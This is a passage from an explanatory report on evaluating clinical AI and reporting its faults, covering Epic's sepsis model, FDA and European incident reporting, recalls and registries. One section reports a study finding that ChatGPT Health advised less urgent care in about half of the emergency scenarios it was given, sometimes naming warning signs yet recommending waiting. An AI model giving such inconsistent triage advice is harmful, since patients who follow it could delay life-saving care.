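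The researchers objected to how Epic had defined sepsis when it built the model. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. This is a serious problem for an early warning system, because a model that is trained on such data and uses medication orders as an input may score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

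Another Michigan team later found evidence of this. The first version's AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions (University of Michigan (2024)).

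Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 could both be correct. But Michigan's figure is more useful to a hospital, which buys an early warning system to detect sepsis before its doctors do.

### A randomised test of the same model

Meanwhile, MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had tested whether the model helped patients. It ran the model in shadow mode for nine months and found that a threshold of 5 would produce fewer than 12 alerts a day in its emergency department. In just over half of cases, the alert came before the patient received antibiotics, so it could have led to earlier treatment (Tarabichi 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*).

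From August to December 2019, the hospital divided patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID numbers. In one group, the alert appeared on the department's tracking board and went to a pharmacist. The pharmacist reviewed the chart, spoke to the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, sped up the blood tests and antibiotics (Cheney, in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*). In the other group, the system recorded the alert but did not show it to anyone.

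Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, reported the results for 598 patients:

| | Alert shown (285) | Alert hidden (313) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |
| Received antibiotics | 67.7% | 70% | Not significant |

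The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Patients received antibiotics sooner without more of them receiving antibiotics, which suggests that the alert did not simply make doctors prescribe more freely.

Epic publicised the trial on its website in September 2021. Epic's director of nursing informatics said that patients got antibiotics "almost an hour faster" and lived longer (Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The median time to antibiotics was 42 minutes shorter, and the difference in deaths could plausibly have been due to chance. The trial's combined measure of survival and time out of hospital is stronger evidence that patients benefited.

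The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so a simpler trigger might have worked as well with the same pharmacist. The trial was also small, and the hospital ended the comparison after five months because the results looked so good that withholding the alert seemed unethical (AJMC). Trials stopped early because of good results tend to overestimate the benefit.

Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued in AJMC that studies like Michigan's test a model "in a vacuum". He was right that a system's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. A mediocre predictor may speed up treatment in a single department with few alerts and a pharmacist ready to respond. But accuracy largely determines how much work staff must do for each patient they help, and a hospital that sends the same alerts to busy ward nurses for 18% of all admissions could get no benefit.

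### Version 2

In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. According to corporate documents STAT had obtained, Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic was also adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relying less on antibiotic orders (STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

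The new definition was Sepsis-3, a 2016 international consensus that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Version 2 also changed the form of the model, which now combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and uses 66 features of the patient's record.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how local training worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. Epic determined the model's structure, inputs and settings. The hospitals matched each input to the equivalent item in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. A hospital that follows these steps gets a model fitted to its own patients but takes on part of the developer's work.

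### Did the study cause the new version?

The Michigan researchers had objected to the billing codes and to the timing of onset, and Epic changed both. STAT's newsletter attributed the overhaul to scrutiny that followed STAT's own investigations (STAT (2022)).

Epic, however, said it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022)). It described the work as an ordinary improvement and said that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose the definition.

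Sources give different release dates. Epic's statement gives no year for "August", and a later Becker's Hospital Review article dates the statement to June 2022, which would put the release in August 2021. But the original article echoes STAT's October 2022 report, Dutta and colleagues give November 2022, and in August 2023 Epic said it had released the update "last fall". Most likely, some customers received version 2 in August 2022 and the rest that autumn, and the June date is a mistake. In 2024 or later, Becker's reprinted the "last fall" remark without saying when Epic made it, so a reader could easily date the release a year or more too late.

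If Epic's starting date is right, the published study cannot have prompted the project. The study could still have influenced it, because about 18 months passed between February 2021 and the release, and Epic could have changed the definition or sped up the work in that time. Epic may also have heard the same criticisms privately. Michigan was a customer, and the data in its study were already 16 months old when the project began.

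Epic said it used the old definition because Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That is plausible, since the training data came from 2013 to 2015, but it doesn't explain why Epic still used the old definition when it released the model in 2018, two years after Sepsis-3 was published. Public criticism is a reasonable guess for why Epic changed the definition in version 2 after leaving it alone for years, but only Epic's internal records from before and after June 2021 could confirm it.

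### What later evaluations found

The best comparison of the two versions is a 2026 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the live alerts while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Wong had also led the Michigan study, and Singh and Tarabichi were co-authors, so the team included critics of the first version and the person who had run the favourable trial.

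Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had given the researchers in a video meeting. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Version 2 therefore still produced about three to seven false alarms for each true one.

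These results somewhat favour version 2, because the researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train that version but not the earlier one. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a completed blood count, since Epic advises that early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, none of which the model could have reliably warned about.

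Dutta and colleagues showed how much measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran one locally trained copy of version 2 in shadow mode on 198,494 encounters and obtained an AUROC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 with one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The choice of patients affected the result even more. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, most of whom were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC with Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

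*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published validations of several Epic tools. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported, and results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's tool for predicting general deterioration performed about as well as Epic reported, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80.

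An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model had since been validated at four health systems (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). This is a fair point, as all three sepsis studies in the analysis tested version 1. The findings were still relevant, however, because Epic had told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, the month Patel and colleagues' search ended. The spokesperson also did not mention the four-system study's warning about alert burden.

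### Why the unit of analysis changes the result

A sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators must decide what counts as one prediction. Suppose a patient's score is above the alert threshold from arrival, and the patient develops sepsis after 60 hours. An evaluator who counts hospitalisations records one success. An evaluator who checks whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours finds that the first 208 of the 240 scores were false alarms and the last 32 were correct.

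Both methods are legitimate. Counting hospitalisations shows whether the model can identify which patients will develop sepsis, while counting predictions shows whether it can predict when.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Counting by hospitalisation, the researchers took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the entire stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Counting by prediction, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, every hour, and looked for sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

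The researchers argue that counting by hospitalisation favours the model. This method discards false alarms that sepsis patients set off more than eight hours before onset. The model also benefits because patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis stayed for 6.8 days. A short visit gives a patient few chances to reach a high score, so part of the 0.86 may come from the model distinguishing short visits from long stays.

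The gap is much smaller in other evaluations of version 2:

| Site | Locally trained? | AUROC by hospitalisation | AUROC by prediction | Time allowed for sepsis to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| University of Michigan | Yes | 0.82 | 0.75 | 12 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 0.85 | 0.81 | 12 hours |
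| Emory Healthcare | Yes | 0.90 | 0.84 | 12 hours |
| MetroHealth | Yes | 0.92 | 0.85 | 12 hours |

Local training may account for some of the difference. The Tufts team also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so it compared patients only with others who had been in hospital for the same time. This is a harder test because the model cannot raise its score by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when it is most common. The 0.62 therefore comes from a copy without local training, tested under a strict method, and should not be taken as typical of version 2.

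The right count for a hospital depends on how its staff will respond to alerts. Counting by hospitalisation is reasonable if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. Wong and colleagues found that staff would then need to evaluate four to eight alerts to find one case. If a nurse has to reassess the patient at every alert, counting by prediction is closer to the nurse's experience, and they found that the number was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour window.

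Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours. This reduces interruptions, but an early false alarm could suppress a later alert shortly before the patient develops sepsis. When the Tufts team simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC by prediction dropped to 0.53. An evaluation that ignores the silencing rule may therefore describe a different system from the one the hospital's clinicians use.

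### A developer that worked with its critics

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the algorithm was biased against Black patients because it relied on a faulty measure of need. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and Black patients received lower scores because they had lower costs than equally sick white patients.

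The researchers could identify the cause because they had unusually good access to data. They had records from a large health system covering more than 100,000 patient-years, as well as the algorithm's inputs and outputs (NEJM Journal Watch). They calculated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers took the result to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. Together they tried a different target for the algorithm, a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec.

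As with Epic's first sepsis model, the developer had trained the software to predict the wrong thing. But Obermeyer and colleagues could offer a fix that kept the same inputs and training process, and the developer could test it quickly. The 84% figure comes from stored data, so it does not show how many hospitals later received a corrected product or whether more Black patients got help.

### A consumer chatbot

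OpenAI's ChatGPT Health answers health questions directly from the public, without a hospital as intermediary. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine* 47 days later, which they described as the first independent one (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026)).

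The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios across 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians determined how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented every scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, which gave 960 interactions (TechBriefly (2026)).

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care in 52% of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes. In some of the failures, it described the warning signs in its explanation but still recommended waiting (Medical Economics).

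The 52% figure applies to written scenarios and is not an estimate of the share of real emergencies that the chatbot would miss. The 960 interactions are also variations on only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could greatly affect the result. Even so, the errors were dangerous, and the mismatch between explanation and recommendation gives OpenAI a specific problem to correct.

OpenAI said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026). This does not address the finding, because someone with worsening breathlessness who asks whether to go to hospital is not asking for a diagnosis or treatment, but can still die from the wrong advice. The developer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied tested a repair, and Epic at least disputed particular numbers. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's general disclaimer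 whether the company accepts the result or plans to change anything.

### Delay, old versions and silence

The chatbot evaluation was exceptionally fast. Evaluations of Epic's model usually took well over a year to appear:

| Evaluation | Data end | Published | Version tested | Latest version at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study | October 2019 | June 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with older sepsis scores | 2020 | August 2023 | 1 | 2 |
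| Four health systems | March 2025 | February 2026 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Mass General Brigham | August 2024 | April 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Tufts Medicine | October 2024 | June 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The comparison from August 2023 found that the model tended to predict sepsis long after clinicians had suspected it. Epic was able to reply that the study "does not reflect the performance of our updated model" because the results had taken more than two and a half years to appear. In Moscow, by contrast, the developer of the mammography software received a report every month. Even 47 days may be too long to wait for results about a chatbot that its developer can change at any time.

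A delay of this kind helps the developer most when customers have already moved to the new version. In May 2025, 125 of Epic's customers were still using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to figures that Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. The Michigan study did not stop Harris Health in Houston from switching on version 1 in December 2022, 18 months after the study came out. Harris Health may have chosen the system before then, because installation takes time.

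STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reported that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or some hospitals turned them off. Those hospitals may have been responding more to the number of alerts than to the journal articles.

Publication has advantages over a private report. It let Patel and colleagues combine results from many hospitals, and it forced Epic and the Michigan researchers to explain publicly how they defined sepsis. It also gave small hospitals evidence they could not have gathered alone. But the published record is incomplete. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, and Epic keeps its own performance documents on a customer-only website.

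No rule requires developers to respond to a journal article, and those that do can choose what to address. Epic has responded to critical studies by citing customers' successes, including a 44% reduction in the odds of death from sepsis. Such results may be genuine, but they do not explain why the model performed badly elsewhere. Before publication, journals could ask the developer whether it accepts the result, whether it has replaced the version tested, and how many customers still use that version. They could print the answers, or note a refusal to answer, next to the study.

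## Reporting to regulators, safety organisations and shared registries

No one can force a developer to respond to a journal article, but if its product is a medical device in the US, it must at least examine complaints about it. *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging that a device on the market is deficient in, for example, its safety, effectiveness or performance. A hospital's letter about missed collapsed lungs would probably qualify. The developer must then decide whether the complaint describes something it has to report to the FDA.

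### Reporting to the FDA

Developers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed the first time.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
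| Developer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and developer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Developer, or the FDA if the developer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Clinician or patient | Any suspected problem | FDA | None, because the report is voluntary |

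Hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports. They are not required to report malfunctions, so an audit team that finds a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone does not have to tell the FDA. The team could report it voluntarily through MedWatch, which FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* describes as open to clinicians, patients and carers.

Suppose a hospital tells the developer that its software missed 15 of 100 collapsed lungs, as in the invented audit described earlier. The developer must decide whether the software malfunctioned, which under FDA rules means failing to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If the developer had advertised a sensitivity of 90%, which the audit could not rule out, it could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. That conclusion would be harder to defend if most of the missed cases came from portable X-ray machines,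 because this would suggest a specific fault that is likely to recur.

FDA's *eMDR* explains that developers must file reports electronically, while hospitals may still file them on paper. Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, personal details, and the names of the reporter and the hospital, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Removing these details protects people who report, but makes it difficult to match a report with the evaluation that prompted it.

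FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields in a published record. They include a description of the problem, how the developer heard of it, whether the developer examined the device, what it did in response and the number of any recall. A developer can also name a study or journal article as its source. If developers filled in every field, outsiders could follow some findings from publication to recall. But the record has no separate field for the software version, which anyone investigating an AI fault would want to know.

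The FDA is replacing MAUDE, the database that most research on device reports has used. Its successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), opened on 11 March 2026, according to *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026). AEMS first covered reports on products such as drugs, vaccines and cosmetics. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May and to publish reports in real time, whereas it updates MAUDE monthly. In late July, the FDA's device data page still listed the move to AEMS as a future step. AEMS should be easier to search, but the FDA warns that it contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports, as MAUDE does.

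FDA staff review a report alongside other information, and the developer investigates the fault. A report does not automatically lead to a recall, and the developer usually starts any recall itself. The FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm and the developer does not act. In the US, "recall" also covers corrections such as a software update or a new warning, so a recalled product may stay in hospitals.

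### Britain and the European Union

In the UK, patients and health professionals can report device problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own bodies for reports from health service staff. Developers use a separate portal, the Manufacturer's Online Reporting Environment (MORE).

The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 took effect on 16 June 2025. They give developers 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the same limits. Both laws cover incidents that could have led to serious harm as well as those that did.

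Both also require trend reports, which are closer to what an evaluator might find. A developer must tell the regulator about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For example, if an update tripled complaints about false alarms, the developer might have to report the increase even though no single false alarm was serious. But trend reports count only problems that someone noticed and passed on. They would also miss a product that has always performed badly for older women, because there would be no rise to report.

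When developers correct a fault, they must send customers a field safety notice, which European regulators publish. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched regulators' websites in 18 European countries for notices about 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found 179 different notices about 39 of the devices. An American hospital could learn from these notices about a fault in a product it also uses, but only if someone there thinks to look at them.

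The EU's AI Act will add its own incident reporting requirement for high-risk AI. Because the device regulation already covers injuries, developers of AI medical devices will have to report under the Act only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Software that performs much worse for one ethnic group might qualify. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Until the rules apply, the device regulation still governs developers' incident reports.

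### Faults that no single patient reveals

Incident reporting works better for a broken pump than for a badly calibrated model. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If one of them is healthy, the software was not necessarily wrong, because it gave that patient a 20% chance of being healthy. If 70 are healthy, the software is badly calibrated, but a doctor who saw only one of the 70 would have no malfunction to report.

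The sepsis alert in Houston had a similar problem. A doctor whose patient did not trigger the alert could not have known that it was missing more than half of all cases. The researchers found this out by counting cases over a year of visits.

Drift is also hard to report as an event. Babic and colleagues describe a triage tool that a hospital tests on its general patients and then uses to manage the queue for intensive care, where patients' characteristics may relate differently to their outcomes. They also describe software trained on obese younger men that clinicians then use for older men who are not obese. Accuracy could decline in both cases without any identifiable breakdown, and the FDA has no category for reporting the change in patients.

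Some faults can be seen only by comparing patients. In another of the paper's examples, skin cancer software relies too heavily on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, so it flags more harmless moles in pale people. A dermatologist who sees one false alarm cannot tell that skin tone caused it.

Clinicians may not report a fault even when they notice it. If triage software is merely unhelpful, doctors may ignore it instead of reporting it, since few would consider unhelpfulness a malfunction. The developer might then receive no safety reports because nobody is using the software.

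Much clinical AI falls outside US device law. Since 2016, the law has excluded most administrative and record-keeping software, and some decision support that lets clinicians check the basis of each recommendation for themselves. AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, are generally not regulated as devices either. A hospital can complain to the developer of such a tool, but the developer has no duty to pass the complaint to the FDA.

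### What the FDA's reports contain

Reports about medical software are a tiny part of the FDA's database. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports about stand-alone software from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million about all devices. Babic and colleagues started with the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and their final data covered 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

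Two products, a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of those reports, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its own breakdown shows only 776, or 82%, for the top four product types. Either way, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. DarioHealth's monitor had 275, but many described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two, and both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Babic and colleagues point out that a company may have many reports because it is unusually careful about filing them.

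The event categories are also unreliable. The FDA's records class two of the 943 events as deaths, but in one report the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and the other contained no sign that the device was involved. In a third case, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, and later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and the software had worked correctly. Someone counting injuries caused by AI would need to read the descriptions to exclude such cases.

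None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Without a date or location, nobody can check whether a fault began with an update or affected a particular type of clinic.

Reports on devices of every kind are also often late or incomplete. Developers filed 71% of 4.4 million reports on time between September 2019 and December 2022, according to MedTech Dive. They filed 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports, so stricter enforcement against a few firms might help considerably.

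The FDA also lets some developers combine many events in one report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of these summaries. In 11% of them, the company wrongly indicated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. In 38%, the company chose "insufficient information" to describe the device problem. The FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending one summary programme, but it continued to grant exemptions that it did not make public.

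It also runs an open programme for summaries of malfunctions. Ren and colleagues classed 552 of the 903 AI devices they studied as eligible for it. Summaries save work when hundreds of customers report the same cracked handle, but they suit AI errors less well, because the details of each patient and image may reveal the cause.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

Three studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records: the study by Ren and colleagues, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025).

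| Study | AI devices | Recalled | Factor associated with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 38.9% of devices with an adverse event report, against 4.0% of those without |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, against 2.6% of those with one |

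The first result could arise because incident reports lead to recalls, because a fault produces both a report and a recall, or because a widely used device gives people more opportunities to find problems. The researchers did not establish whether the reports or the recalls came first.

Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 26 of the 40 recalled devices, and Ren and colleagues found neither an American report nor a European safety notice for 22 of their 43. The researchers may have missed some reports because they could not match the product names. Even so, many recalls probably began another way, such as with the developer's own tests or with customer complaints that fell below the reporting threshold. An evaluator's letter could have prompted some of these recalls without leaving a public record.

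Lack of clinical testing before sale appears to be a warning sign for recall, but it may not be a cause, since companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, those with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The difference was much clearer for devices that combined software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone.

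Recalls of AI devices are not always caused by a failure of the AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for hardware problems, such as a probe handle that might crack and grease that caused marks on head scans. Most of the recalls they counted, 85 of 113, involved software, but many of those were for ordinary defects such as lost images or a slow start-up. One device was recalled for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, the sort of fault that independent evaluations find.

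Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still unresolved in November 2024, 20 of them after more than three years. A hospital that checks only whether a product has been recalled could therefore miss whether the developer has finished the repair, which is more important. The study counted each pairing of a recall with a device separately, so a single fault in several products could add several recalls to the total.

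### A surgical navigation system

Reports are hardest to interpret when the harm is certain but AI's role in it is not. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. One of TruDi's features calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Acclarent, which sold TruDi, announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning. In court filings, Acclarent says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it.

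TruDi had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, one of them of an injury. Over roughly the next four years, the agency received at least 100. Those reports described injuries to at least 10 people, and most alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

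The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI caused any of the injuries. Surgeons may have performed many more operations with TruDi after 2021, and a lawsuit or news story can prompt people to report older events. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused the alleged injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

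To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and system logs showing whether the surgeon had used an AI feature. The company and the hospitals are most likely to have this information, which is not available from public reports alone.

Reuters also found a report that resembles an evaluator's finding. Someone told the FDA that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, "wrongly labels fetal structures", but did not report any patient harm. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes the software, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. The complaint reached the public database, but there is no sign it changed the product.

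Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, so its staff could easily overlook a pattern in these. It also has fewer specialists to look for patterns. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one important unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

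### ECRI and Patient Safety Organizations

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical technology, accepts reports that the FDA's rules would not require. It has run a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the network to AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report suspected errors, wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour, including problems caught before they reached a patient. The tool does not have to be a medical device, so a hospital could report an AI scribe that added a drug the patient never took.

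ECRI sorts each report by urgency. Its clinical and engineering experts then investigate and tell the person who sent the report what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to developers, healthcare providers and regulators, describing the problem and recommending ways to reduce the risk. This could solve the problem described earlier, in which a developer advises only the hospital that complained. Someone at each hospital must still pass the warning to ward staff.

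ECRI cannot order a recall or make a developer hand over data. Its influence depends on hospitals following its advice and on developers wanting to keep those hospitals as customers. It still needs someone to notice a problem, although an evaluator could submit audit results as evidence of a risk.

ECRI launched the expansion with a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

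These figures cannot be used to estimate how often AI makes mistakes. The 9% is about 11 people, and even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. People who work in patient safety may hear about more errors than other staff do, or they may miss those that clinicians correct without reporting. Respondents also judged for themselves whether an output was wrong. The most useful result may be that 35% were unsure, because if safety leaders do not know whether their AI has made an error, their hospitals are probably not checking systematically.

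The survey also suggests that the FDA's system leaves out much of the AI in hospitals, because many of the most commonly encountered tools are not medical devices. Scribes were the most common, at 37%, followed by decision support built into health records and language-model assistants, both at 31%.

ECRI and its subsidiary, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, also run a Patient Safety Organization. The US government certifies these organisations to collect and analyse safety reports from healthcare providers. A 2005 law keeps the material that providers prepare for them confidential and generally prevents its use in lawsuits. ECRI's organisation has gathered more than eight million reports on safety events of all kinds.

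This protection makes it easier for a hospital to admit that its staff trusted a wrong AI output, or that it set a threshold badly. The Patient Safety Organization can compare similar reports from many hospitals and advise all of them. But because the reports are confidential, a developer may hear of a general pattern without the example cases its engineers need, and researchers cannot check which reports led to a change. These reports do not replace those the FDA requires, so ECRI encourages hospitals to use every channel that applies.

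### Registries that combine results

Registries avoid some weaknesses of incident reports because they collect routine results, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Researchers argued in an editorial, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), that device safety ultimately depends on this kind of active surveillance, using data from ordinary care.

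The American College of Radiology runs one such registry for imaging AI, called Assess-AI. It compares the software's outputs with radiologists' reports and lets a hospital see its results alongside those of other sites. If agreement falls at one hospital, its staff can start by looking at local equipment or patients. If it falls everywhere after an update, the developer is the obvious one to tell.

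Pooling also lets hospitals check how well software works for small groups of patients. Suppose a hospital finds that its software missed two of five collapsed lungs in children. Software with a true sensitivity of 85% would do at least that badly about one time in six by chance, so the hospital could not conclude much. If 20 hospitals pooled their results and found that the software had missed 40 of 100, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

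Registries that use the radiologist's report as the correct answer cannot find cases that the radiologist and the software both missed. The hospitals that join are also likely to be those with the staff and computer systems to take part, so the results may not apply to small or rural hospitals. A registry also has to record which version and threshold each site uses, or its averages may combine results from products that behave quite differently.

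Information from registries can also reach the FDA. The agency allows some developers to submit adverse event reports using information from registries, electronic health records or insurance claims, and it marks these reports in MAUDE. But the reports describe events, so the FDA would need a different kind of report to receive a registry's figures on sensitivity or calibration.

### Who should do the monitoring?

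In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It received more than 100, and MedTech Dive found that industry and hospitals each wanted to avoid new duties.

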